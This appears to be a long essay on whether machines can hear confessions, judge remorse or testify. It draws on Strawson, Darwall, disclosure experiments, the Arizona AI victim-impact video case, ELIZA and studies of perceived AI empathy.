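Chatbots usually respond differently to a confession than to a joke, which is some evidence of uptake in the minimal sense. Searle would reply that a machine can sort confessions from jokes without knowing what either is. Green and Michel set aside the question of whether machines have minds, and hold that we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs if we can't explain its behaviour as well without them. This standard will satisfy someone who agrees with Dennett, but not someone who thinks beliefs need original intentionality.

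If the Lucerne system gave GPT-4o only Whisper's transcript, as Haslbauer's description suggests, GPT-4o also couldn't have detected a shaking voice or a long silence before the word "brother". People often recognise a confession by such signs.

Green and Michel argue that a machine could perform speech acts as a *proxy*, much as a tax official makes demands on behalf of a state. Their main example is an imaginary traffic robot that stops speeding drivers, asks about their circumstances and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that its warnings would be real warnings, given on behalf of the police. They claim only that such a robot is technically possible, and say they know of nobody who has built one.

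A priest who absolves someone also acts on another's behalf, and a church with different doctrines could probably appoint a machine to do this. Green and Michel grant that almost anything can serve as a proxy for an act that depends on a fixed convention, because a proxy needs no minimum intelligence to be appointed. A church's decision to let a machine pronounce a formula would therefore not show that the machine understands, any more than the German bishops' position shows that it doesn't.

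Green and Michel are less hopeful that a machine can play a friend's part in the conversation. Sympathy is sincere only if the speaker feels it, so they conclude that a machine without experiences would be insincere whenever it sympathised with someone.

### Authority to blame and to forgive

So far the speaker has needed a hearer who recognises the confession, but confessing also gives the hearer an opportunity to blame or forgive. P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* helps to explain these responses. If someone treads on your hand by accident, Strawson pointed out, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, which respond to the good or ill will that people show us. We can also feel indignation on behalf of others, and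 guilt or remorse about ourselves.

Strawson contrasted these with the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or cure. We take this attitude toward people whose minds are severely disturbed, and sometimes toward anyone, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement. He thought someone who regards you wholly objectively may talk and even negotiate with you, but can't really quarrel or reason with you.

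A man who confesses to betraying his brother risks indignation. If the hearer responds to everything he says with the same calm kindness, he may feel handled. Human professionals can do this too, and sceptical theologians admired the Lucerne avatar for its even temper. A chatbot can be made to write "That was a terrible thing to do", but if it feels no indignation, the man still hasn't faced anyone's. He could also close the chat window and ask for a gentler answer.

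In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall built on Strawson's lecture. Suppose a stranger is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives him a reason to move just as it gives anyone nearby a reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off, which presupposes that you have the authority to demand it and that he is answerable to you. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him *second-personal*, because it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. Someone who confesses accepts that the hearer has this authority before the hearer has claimed it.

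Darwall also distinguishes the authority of the person wronged from the authority everybody shares as a member of the moral community. On this view, the victim can resent the wrong, demand an apology and forgive. Other people, including the friend across the table, can blame the wrongdoer but can't forgive on the victim's behalf.

A person can witness a confession without having the power to forgive it, so the friend need not be only half a witness. Suppose the man confesses to his brother's widow in a hospital corridor, knowing that a porter beside them can hear. The porter has no power to forgive him but has plainly witnessed a confession. If the widow later asks the porter what the man said, he can tell her, and she can reproach him if he lies.

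If the porter had also informed on the brother, most people would say he had lost any standing to blame the other informer, much as the confessor in canon 977 can't absolve his own partner. He may still understand the confession better than anyone else in the building, so a witness doesn't need authority over the speaker. The porter remains answerable in both versions, since others can ask him what he heard and hold him to his answer.

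This helps the machine's defender, because a chatbot's inability to forgive doesn't disqualify it as a witness. But it is harder to show that a chatbot is answerable. Darwall thinks that to be answerable, someone must be able to recognise a demand as legitimate and hold themselves to it. A chatbot can write that the widow has every right to ask, but that isn't enough to show that her right makes any difference to it after the conversation ends.

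### Saying more to a computer

Some people prefer a listener without authority. In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California published *It's only a computer*, an experiment in which a virtual interviewer on a screen questioned 239 adults in what resembled a health screening. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person was controlling it from another room. Whatever participants had been told, the system was actually automated in some interviews and run by human operators in others. This let the researchers separate the effect of participants' beliefs from the effect of the system's performance.

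Participants who thought they were talking to a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

Some of these participants were talking to a hidden operator, who could understand every word and might have been moved, but they had not knowingly told a human anything. This reverses Searle's room, where the speaker thinks somebody understands and the man inside doesn't. In Moran's terms, the operator was closer to an eavesdropper than to someone being told something.

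One explanation is that people speak freely to machines because nobody is there to judge them. The lower scores for fear and impression management support this explanation, but a later study suggests it is incomplete. In 2017 Lucas and colleagues reported that American service members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan disclosed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which went into their military records, or on an anonymous version of it. Nobody could judge them from the anonymous form either, so the interviewer's attentive manner may have helped. In a second, larger group, the difference from the anonymous form only approached statistical significance.

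People may therefore want something that responds like a listener but has no power over them. *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) presents a survey by the magazine *U.S. Catholic* and an essay by a 17-year-old who helps to lead a parish youth group. The 17-year-old points out that a chatbot never seems irritable and never calls a question ridiculous. Yet only 16 per cent of the readers who answered the survey would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, and 72 per cent would not. Readers of a Catholic magazine who choose to answer a survey aren't typical of the population, and people may not act in front of a screen as they expect to.

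If confessing means accepting someone's authority to blame you, a man who chooses a machine because it can't blame him has avoided part of confessing. But people can reduce their fear of judgement without avoiding that part. The Church requires confessionals to have a fixed grille for people who don't want to show their faces, and many Catholics prefer a priest who doesn't know them. A grille or an unfamiliar priest makes it easier for them to speak, but they are still speaking to someone who can tell them they did wrong.

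Telling a machine first could also prepare people to talk to a pastor. stol.it's report on Lucerne suggests that AI might help in this way those who are at first too ashamed to turn to anybody. The experiments can't show how often people would then go to a pastor. They also measured how people talk about their health and feelings, and a person may be more willing to admit to nightmares than to having sold his brother's address.

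### The seal and the chat log

A priest who hears a confession may not reveal it for any reason (canon 983), and may not use what he has learned to the penitent's disadvantage, even if nobody could find out (canon 984). If he directly breaks this *seal*, he is automatically excommunicated. Since its revision in 2021, the Church's criminal law also expressly punishes anyone who records a real or simulated sacramental confession with a technical device (canon 1386). The Lucerne team transcribed its conversations but didn't present them as confessions of either kind.

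Secular law doesn't always respect the seal. In 2025 Washington State passed a law that would have required priests to report child abuse even when they learned of it in confession, forcing them to break either the law or the seal. A federal judge blocked that requirement in July.

A company that stores chats has no comparable duty to go to prison for its users. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing copyright claims by newspapers and authors against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The general duty to keep new chats lasted until late September. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Neither order required that the users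 be suspected of anything.

Removing names wouldn't necessarily protect the speaker of the example sentence. If he had typed where the brother was hiding and the date the pursuers came, a relative could identify him from the story alone.

American courts recognise *privileges*, which let people keep certain confidential communications out of evidence, including much of what they tell a lawyer or a member of the clergy. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that an executive's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. The executive, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude to work on his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the executive couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what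 users typed and disclose it to others, including the authorities. He also refused to protect the documents as preparation for a trial, because the lawyers hadn't told their client to produce them.

The ruling concerned legal advice, but a person who confessed a wrong to a chatbot would have similar difficulty claiming clergy privilege. That privilege normally depends on speaking in confidence to a member of the clergy who is acting in that role, and an avatar of Jesus is not a member of the clergy.

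Also in February 2026, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to let a company see how a plaintiff without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The law protects a litigant's own preparations unless the litigant reveals them to an opponent or in a way likely to put them in an opponent's hands, and the judge found that typing them into ChatGPT had done neither. The judge described such programs as tools, not persons, so on this reasoning the preparations stayed protected partly because the plaintiff had not shared them with anyone.

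## Accusation and remorse before a machine judge

The Michigan judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool that a litigant had used. Suppose another court lets a program pass sentence. A jury has convicted a man of helping to murder his brother by selling the address where the brother was hiding. The brother's widow speaks first. She tells the man it is his doing that her daughter still lays a place at supper for her father. The man then says, "I told them where my brother was hiding," and that he would give anything to have kept quiet. The program must set his prison term, which depends partly on whether he is sorry.

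### Why courts want remorse, and how they look for it

Bennett (2016), in *The Role of Remorse in Criminal Justice*, points out that why we should care about remorse depends on what punishment is for. The last column of the table applies his distinctions to the program.

| Aim of punishment | Why remorse might matter | What the program would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing crime | A sorry offender may be less likely to offend again | Predict what he will do |
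| Rehabilitation | Remorse is a sign of moral or social improvement | Tell whether he has changed |
| Retribution | Remorse might alter what he deserves | Decide whether it does, and by how much |
| Expressing condemnation | Remorse shows that the message has got through | Condemn him, and recognise that he has taken it in |

A program might do the first of these well without knowing what a brother is, just as insurers predict car crashes without understanding drivers. The last is much harder because it makes the sentence one side of an exchange, and the man can't take in condemnation if nobody on the bench condemns him.

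Judges have to decide what counts as a sign of remorse. The American federal sentencing guidelines allow a shorter sentence for "acceptance of responsibility" and list evidence of it that can be checked from the case file, such as paying the victim back before the verdict, surrendering promptly, or helping the police recover stolen goods. Yet the guidelines tell appeal courts to defer to the sentencing judge, who is in a "unique position" to evaluate the defendant. Bennett infers that judges go by how the defendant behaves in front of them. He reports that jurors who vote for the death penalty name lack of remorse as their most compelling reason. Parole boards often look for remorse too, which is hard on innocent prisoners because they can't be sorry for something they didn't do.

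There is little reason to think people read signs of remorse well. When Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues interviewed 23 judges for a 2014 study, some judges saw remorse in behaviour that others took as a sign of its absence. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of some 200 reports on lie detection and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students. Most of those experiments involved lies with little at stake, so they don't measure how well a judge recognises false remorse. But a judge who is confident of seeing it in a defendant's face has no good evidence for that confidence and rarely finds out about mistakes.

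A program wouldn't obviously improve on this. Engineers would need to train it on recordings of defendants who were truly sorry and others who were pretending, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. If the engineers used judges' opinions instead, the program would learn the judges' mistakes. If they used records of who offended again, it would learn to predict reoffending, and the man who sold his only brother's address may be very unlikely to do so again even if he feels no remorse. Bennett suggests that the best available system may be one that acknowledges remorse as appropriate without penalising people who can't show it to an official's satisfaction. A program that ignored faces would at least treat a stiff or frightened defendant no worse than a good actor.

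### Whether a robot could believe the widow

The program also has to decide whether to believe what people tell it. In *Could robot judges believe?*, Gless (2023) asks whether a robot could believe evidence at all. She discusses a Swiss case in which a driver ran over and badly injured a woman on a scooter. The driver had ignored several warnings from the car's drowsiness detector before the accident. Nobody could reconstruct the driver's condition afterwards, so the judge had to accept the detector's assessment as proof or decide without it.

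In everyday speech, we might say that the detector believed the driver was tired. But if belief is a psychological state, a robot without a psyche has no beliefs. Gless doesn't try to settle that dispute and focuses instead on *legal belief*, a notion she takes from the legal scholar Sarah Summers. A judge legally believes something if she trusts the result of a process that followed all the relevant procedural rules. A robot seems well qualified by that definition, since engineers can program it never to break a rule.

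Gless still opposes letting robots judge defendants as long as robots cannot explain their beliefs. A criminal trial calls a person to account, and the European Court of Human Rights requires courts to give reasons that the defendant and the public can understand. Gless thinks that letting a machine judge someone without giving reasons would violate that person's dignity.

Gless submitted her article about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She wants an explanation of how the robot reached its belief. A current language model can write several pages of reasons for a criminal sentence, but its reports about its own workings are unreliable, so those pages may not meet her condition. Human judges may also write down reasons that had little to do with their decisions, but they can be held to the reasons they publish. If a judge calls tears proof of remorse in one case,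 a defence lawyer can quote her in a later one. Engineers could store a program's past reasons and make it consult them, which would bring it closer to what Gless asks for.

Her article is about establishing facts. Remorse is harder to detect than drowsiness, because a drowsiness detector can measure eyelid movements and steering, and researchers can check independently whether drivers have slept.

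### Judges whom others could judge

Even a program that explained itself perfectly would fail a test proposed by the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect arguments about machines' errors to weaken as the machines improve, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would survive the improvement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

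1. In a democracy, people govern themselves as equals.
2. Anyone who judges another person exercises power over that person.
3. Such power is compatible with equality only if the two could change places, so that the judge is liable to the same kind of judgement.
4. A machine can't take the defendant's place.
5. So a machine should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury. A juror who convicts somebody this year could be on trial next year, and knowing this may make the juror think "there but for the grace of God go I". They add that courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants.

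The third premise is plausible for juries but less so for professional judges. A well-paid judge who sentences a man for stealing food is subject to the same law, but she is very unlikely ever to need to steal food. If being subject to the law in principle is enough to qualify her, the requirement may do little to produce the fellow feeling that makes the idea attractive. The argument also concerns the right to judge more than understanding. A juror who misunderstood the whole trial would still meet the requirement, because he could stand trial too.

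A defendant might care more about accuracy and consistency than about whether his judge could also be sent to prison. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges read identical files and said what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a large fine. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Some evidence for this comes from bail hearings. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could have jailed about 40 per cent fewer defendants before trial without any increase in crime.

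But bail decisions have a measurable outcome, since a released defendant either commits another offence or doesn't. No later event shows how many years an informer deserved. A program could easily sentence more consistently than fifty judges and still be consistently too harsh. For predicting what a defendant will do, Huq's proposal therefore seems better than insisting on a human judge. Accuracy is harder to define in condemning him, and it matters more who does it.

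### The dead man's statement

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, an unarmed 37-year-old army veteran, at a stoplight after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that nearly 50 people submitted written statements on Pelkey's behalf. On 1 May 2025, his relatives and friends addressed a human judge in person in Phoenix. Finally, the family played an AI-generated video in which Pelkey appeared to speak.

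Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to find anything to say herself. She wrote a script for him and made the video with her husband and a friend, using pictures and recordings of him. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* quotes the video's opening, which introduced the figure as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The figure then told Horcasitas it was a shame they had met in those circumstances. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* quotes the next part: "In another life, we probably could have been friends." The figure added that he believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives.

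Wales has said she had her own opinions about whether she forgave the man. According to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, she thought it important "not to make Chris say what I was feeling". The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and felt the forgiveness was genuine. He gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, although prosecutors had asked for nine. The law allowed seven to 21 years, with a presumptive term of ten and a half, which judges impose unless they find reasons to depart from it.

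Lang may have meant only that Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, which could well be true. But that doesn't mean Pelkey forgave him, just as a man who would have repaid a loan if he had lived hasn't repaid it. If only the person wronged can forgive a wrong, nobody in the courtroom had the authority to forgive this killing, and Wales didn't claim it for herself. The video showed Pelkey forgiving Horcasitas, which he had never done. Lang does seem to have known whose work the video was. According to 404 Media's report of the hearing, he told the family that they had demanded the maximum sentence, yet had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it".

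Horcasitas appealed the same day. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) summarises the reply from the state and the family that the video was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos shown at such hearings. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The three judges described the video as a depiction of Pelkey and his thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". *AI video of his victim played during trial* (KJZZ, 2026) reports their finding that the video erased the distinction between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and what he might actually have said. By the end of October, prosecutors were appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

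A message of forgiveness could help to lengthen a sentence, because a victim who forgives his killer can seem an even greater loss. Wales told KJZZ that the family's job was to humanise her brother. The appeals court concluded that the video had played some part in the sentence, but nobody can say how much of the extra year and a half came from it rather than from the living people who had spoken before. A label like the disclosure at the start may help little. Everyone in the room knew that Pelkey hadn't said these words, and the judge still spoke of hearing his forgiveness.

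### The testimony gap

One explanation for what was wrong with the video is that nobody could properly take responsibility for what it said. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make a general argument of this kind about machines in *The Testimony Gap*. Robert Sparrow holds that remorse depends on having a life and an expressive body, but he says that readers can reject that view and still accept the newer argument, as long as they agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do.

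The other premise comes from Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act that makes the speaker responsible for justifying it. Someone who claims that a wire is pure copper should also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. These commitments extend to behaviour. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but can't mean it, because the child has no idea that a fire is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. Similarly, if the informer told the court how sorry he was and then asked the police for the rest of his fee, people would doubt that he had meant it.

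If asserting requires responsibility and machines can't be responsible, then machines can't assert anything, and their output is worthless as testimony unless a human being vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap. They think people overlook it because somebody has usually vouched for a machine long before anyone consults it, as a manufacturer or regulator does for a breath-testing device. The arrangement can be unjust when the person who has to vouch can't check how the machine reached its result.

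Sparrow and Flenady compare AI to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. But the parrot has made no claim that it could defend or withdraw. They say that AI outputs are like the squawk and have no conceptual content at all. They concede that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and can't also be green, but object that it can't stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so their objection depends on responsibility, as does their title argument. A reader who thinks that a model's words have content for some other reason can still accept that nobody can hold the model to its words.

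The argument also allows a court to use a machine's output as evidence, as it uses a tyre mark. By Brandom's own account, a reliable parrot's words give its hearers a reason to believe something, even though they aren't testimony. On the assurance view, the court would lack somebody who had given their word.

Freiman agrees that machines have no intentions and can't be responsible, but he objects to treating everything they say as physical evidence, like a tyre mark, because people learn things from conversational programs by understanding sentences. To count as what he calls AI-testimony, an output must state or imply a proposition, be generated and delivered by an AI with no human directly involved, and come across to the hearer much as a person's testimony would. If the proposition is also true, the hearer can gain knowledge from it. A virtual assistant that looks up and reports the latest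 vaccination figures qualifies. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction does not, and neither does a phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, because the brother composed the message.

The Pelkey video fails the second condition in the same way, since Wales wrote the words. Whatever was wrong with the video, the problem was not that a machine testified. If the family had asked a chatbot to compose the statement from Pelkey's letters, it might have met all three conditions except the requirement of truth. It is hard to see what would make "I forgive you" true when the speaker is dead.

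Wales's vouching for the video also doesn't make it an act of forgiveness by her brother. A chemist can vouch for a machine's finding that a powder is cocaine, because anyone who has checked the finding can assert it. Wales could likewise vouch that her brother was a forgiving man. But forgiving is an act, and her promise that he would have performed it doesn't mean that he did. Freiman's theory doesn't solve this problem, because it explains how hearers gain knowledge and deals little with forgiveness, accusation or remorse.

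### Being answerable for listening

In the imagined hearing, the machine is the judge. Sparrow and Flenady say that moral agency is necessary for evaluating reasons as well as for giving them, which would disqualify the program as a judge too. They argue mostly about giving reasons, but Brandom's premise can be extended to evaluating them. A judge who accepts the widow's account commits herself to giving up any belief that conflicts with it and to being ready to explain why she believed the widow. If accepting a claim consists in taking on these commitments, a machine that nobody can ask for reasons hasn't accepted the widow's claim, even if its internal state has changed.

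That seems too strict for hearers in general. A three-year-old accepts what her mother tells her and can't be expected to justify it. Jurors in England and the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody concludes that they didn't take in the testimony.

Jurors are answerable for how they reach a verdict. In 1994 the English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial for Stephen Young, whom a jury had convicted of murdering a married couple. Four of the jurors had used a Ouija board in their hotel to ask the dead husband who killed him, and the board had spelled out Young's name. A second jury heard the evidence and convicted him again, so the first verdict was probably right. The Court of Appeal had objected to how the first jurors reached it. They owed it to everyone in the case to decide on the evidence they had heard in court, and a correct result didn't excuse their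 failure to do so.

A hearer can learn from testimony without being answerable, but one that people depend on for a fair hearing can wrong them by listening badly. If a sentencing program gave a widow's testimony no weight because of a software fault, she would have a complaint even if the prison term was correct. She could bring it only against the people who built the program or appointed it as a judge.

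A court could make a human judge sign the program's sentences and answer for them, which would settle whom to blame. But if the judge hadn't listened to the widow and the defendant, she would be vouching for a hearing she hadn't conducted. To answer for the sentence properly, she would have to listen closely to both of them, which would repeat much of the program's work.

### A human being to face

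The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution already gives criminal defendants something like a right to an answerable speaker, because it entitles them to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, this right has covered only "testimonial" statements, roughly those that somebody makes to serve as evidence. In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) asks what should happen when machines produce such statements. In his hypothetical case, robots collect DNA at the scene of a triple murder, drones fly it to an automated laboratory, an AI system declares a match, and a language model writes the report. The prosecutor asks who the defence could question as a witness.

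Coleman argues that where the police replace human analysts with machines, the prosecution must produce a live human witness or the court must exclude the machine's statement. He argues that handing over the program's code would not be enough, partly because cross-examination can expose errors. But he also argues that even a perfectly reliable machine would fall short, because the defendant's dignity requires a human accuser to face him, acknowledge him and let him take part in his own defence. He proposes that courts choose a "proximate witness" by considering people's involvement with the system, their knowledge of it, how well they represent it and their responsibility for it. For sampling robots, this might be a designer who also oversees their operation.

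In their account of the testimony gap, Sparrow and Flenady say that someone must vouch for a machine, but they leave the community to decide who may. Coleman makes this more practical by proposing that the defendant have a right to question that person, and that the prosecution's evidence be excluded if nobody suitable comes forward. The designer may still not know why the system declared this particular match, so the defendant could end up questioning an engineer who can explain the system but not the accusation. Coleman allows that courts might require the machine as well as the human, which would help with errors if lawyers could test it.

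His rule wouldn't have decided the Pelkey case, because American courts generally don't apply the right of confrontation at sentencing. Horcasitas relied on the broader guarantee of due process, and his lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that he had no meaningful opportunity to rebut the video. This resembles a confrontation claim, since no lawyer could have asked Pelkey whether he meant what he seemed to say.

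Coleman writes about witnesses, but his argument from dignity seems to apply at least as well to judges. If a defendant is entitled to have a human being acknowledge him while accusing him, it would be strange to deny him the same acknowledgment from whoever sends him to prison. The argument would also give the widow a claim to that acknowledgment, although the Sixth Amendment protects only the accused. A human judge might still not listen, so the right would guarantee only a judge who is capable of listening and whom the widow or the defendant could reproach for failing to.

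Fakti.bg's *Arizona Court Overturns Conviction Over AI Video of Victim* (the headline is wrong, as the conviction was not overturned) reports that Wales intends to deliver the message in her own name at the new hearing. She can tell the judge that her brother was a forgiving man, and whether she forgives Horcasitas for what he did to her.

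## Grief told to a program, from ELIZA to chatbots

A court gave Stacey Wales a day to speak to a judge about her brother. Most mourners have to find their own listener. People have been typing their troubles into computers since the 1960s, starting with ELIZA, a program so simple that anyone can work out its replies by hand.

### Working out ELIZA's replies by hand

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the program in *ELIZA* (1966). It followed a *script*, a separate list of rules. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflected back what patients said. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes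 the therapist has a reason for asking.

ELIZA produced a typical reply in four steps:

1. It looked up each word in a dictionary of *keywords*. On the way it replaced "my" with "your" and "I" with "you".
2. It chose the keyword with the highest *rank*. In DOCTOR, "I" has rank 0, "my" has 2 and "machine" has 50, so "A machine killed my brother" would get the reply "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".
3. It used a *decomposition rule* for that keyword to divide the sentence into parts.
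4. It used a *reassembly rule* to build a reply from a stock phrase, often with some of those parts. Most decomposition rules had several reassembly rules, which ELIZA used in turn.

If a mourner typed "My brother is dead" and then "I told them where my brother was hiding," ELIZA would select the keyword "my" in both sentences. In the second, "was" has the same rank, but "my" comes first. The table applies the rules in the script Weizenbaum printed with his paper.

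| What the rule looks for | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Any words, or none | (none) | YOU TOLD THEM WHERE |
| "Your" | YOUR | YOUR |
| Any words, or none | (none) | (none) |
| A family word | BROTHER | BROTHER |
| Any words, or none | IS DEAD | WAS HIDING |
| **Reply** | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY WAS HIDING |

The pursuers might have asked the same question. ELIZA processes "is dead" and "was hiding" in the same way, as words that follow a family word, so if the mourner had typed the two sentences in the opposite order, it would have answered the news of the death with "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY IS DEAD".

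Each time ELIZA selected "my" as the keyword, it also stored a second reply, built from one of four patterns picked at random. It could print this reply later, when the user typed something without keywords. The mourner might type "Nothing helps" and read "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR BROTHER IS DEAD", as if someone had been thinking about the brother all along. Weizenbaum's published sample conversation ends with a reply of this kind. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got his original code running again after some sixty years and found that it reproduced the sample except in two places.

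Weizenbaum compared ELIZA's method to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. He made the comparison fourteen years before Searle described the Chinese room, whose occupant is much harder to catch out than the foreigner. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a hearer could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. ELIZA failed that test because it couldn't draw even simple conclusions, such as that a dead man was no longer hiding.

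### Weizenbaum against Colby

Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. Weizenbaum thought they maintained their own sense of being heard and understood by crediting the program with knowledge and insight. He added that this sense can be an illusion between people too.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* indicates that others wanted privacy too. When Weizenbaum suggested recording everybody's conversations, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts.

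The secretary, whose story people usually tell to show how easily a machine can fool someone, seems to have known that the program could not think less of her or repeat what she had typed. She asked only Weizenbaum, who could do both, to leave the room.

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to study how people mistake such programs for intelligent ones, and never meant to build a chatbot. The programmer Bernie Cosell then wrote his own version, which spread over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and researchers took ELIZA for an attempt at artificial intelligence.

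The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped for much more from such programs. In 1966 he and two colleagues described a similar one of their own. They suggested that, if it proved beneficial, hospitals short of therapists could have a computer handle several hundred patients an hour, while human therapists helped design and run the system.

Weizenbaum was appalled, and in the 1976 book he rejected Colby's proposal as immoral. He said explicitly that technical infeasibility was not his reason. He accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric judgements and might sometimes get them right, but he thought nobody should give them such tasks, or any task that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

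Whether a machine should listen to the bereaved is a separate question from whether it can understand them. Someone could believe that a future machine will understand grief perfectly and still think it wrong to hand mourners over to it, or believe that no machine ever will and see no harm in letting a widow talk to one. ELIZA's mechanism is evidence that ELIZA didn't understand, but not that machines can't understand or that they shouldn't listen.

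Weizenbaum didn't entirely separate the two claims. One of his reasons was that a therapist has to share in the patient's experience and come to understand it through empathy. That reason depends on machines lacking empathy, and would no longer hold if a machine had it. A purely moral argument needs a different reason. Suppose a man sends an actor to his father's funeral in his place. Even if the actor comforts the widow better than the man would have, the man has failed her because he owed her his own presence.

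John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was capable of it. This is a good reply when the alternative is no therapist, which was the situation Colby had in mind. Weizenbaum had anticipated a similar argument, and described a troubled patient who reportedly got help from a machine that answered "yes" or "no" at random. He wrote that fortune cookies could have done the same, except that the patient trusted the computer because it looked like science, and he called this fraud. But most people who confide in a chatbot today know what it is, so they aren't victims of fraud. The funeral example is harder to answer, although it applies much more to a hospital that replaces its chaplain with a program than to a widow who chooses to type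 to one.

### Experiments on feeling heard

Psychologists have begun to test part of Colby's question of whether such programs could help. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation they were in, and sent each of them a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some replies from each source were labelled as coming from the other. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. When the labels were true, these effects roughly cancelled out, and both kinds of reply did equally well. Outside raters found that Bing Chat concentrated on emotional support, while people gave more practical suggestions.

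In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht tested whether more skilled human writers would do better. Their 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | GPT-4's lead without labels | GPT-4's lead with labels |
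|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Lay people chosen for compassionate replies | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | 197 | The same | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | – | 0.50 |

Labels more than halved the lead in the second and third experiments but did not remove it. The crisis-line result is weaker evidence against human experts than it looks, because only five volunteers wrote replies, and they were trained for telephone calls. The raters were also judging comfort meant for somebody else.

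In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues isolated the effect of believing that a reply came from a human. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than people who thought an AI had. They thought less of the reply if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

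In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice as more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by AI, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.27. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random reader of the "human" advice would give a higher rating than a random reader of the "AI" advice about 58 per cent of the time. Advice labelled as written jointly by a human and an AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI alone.

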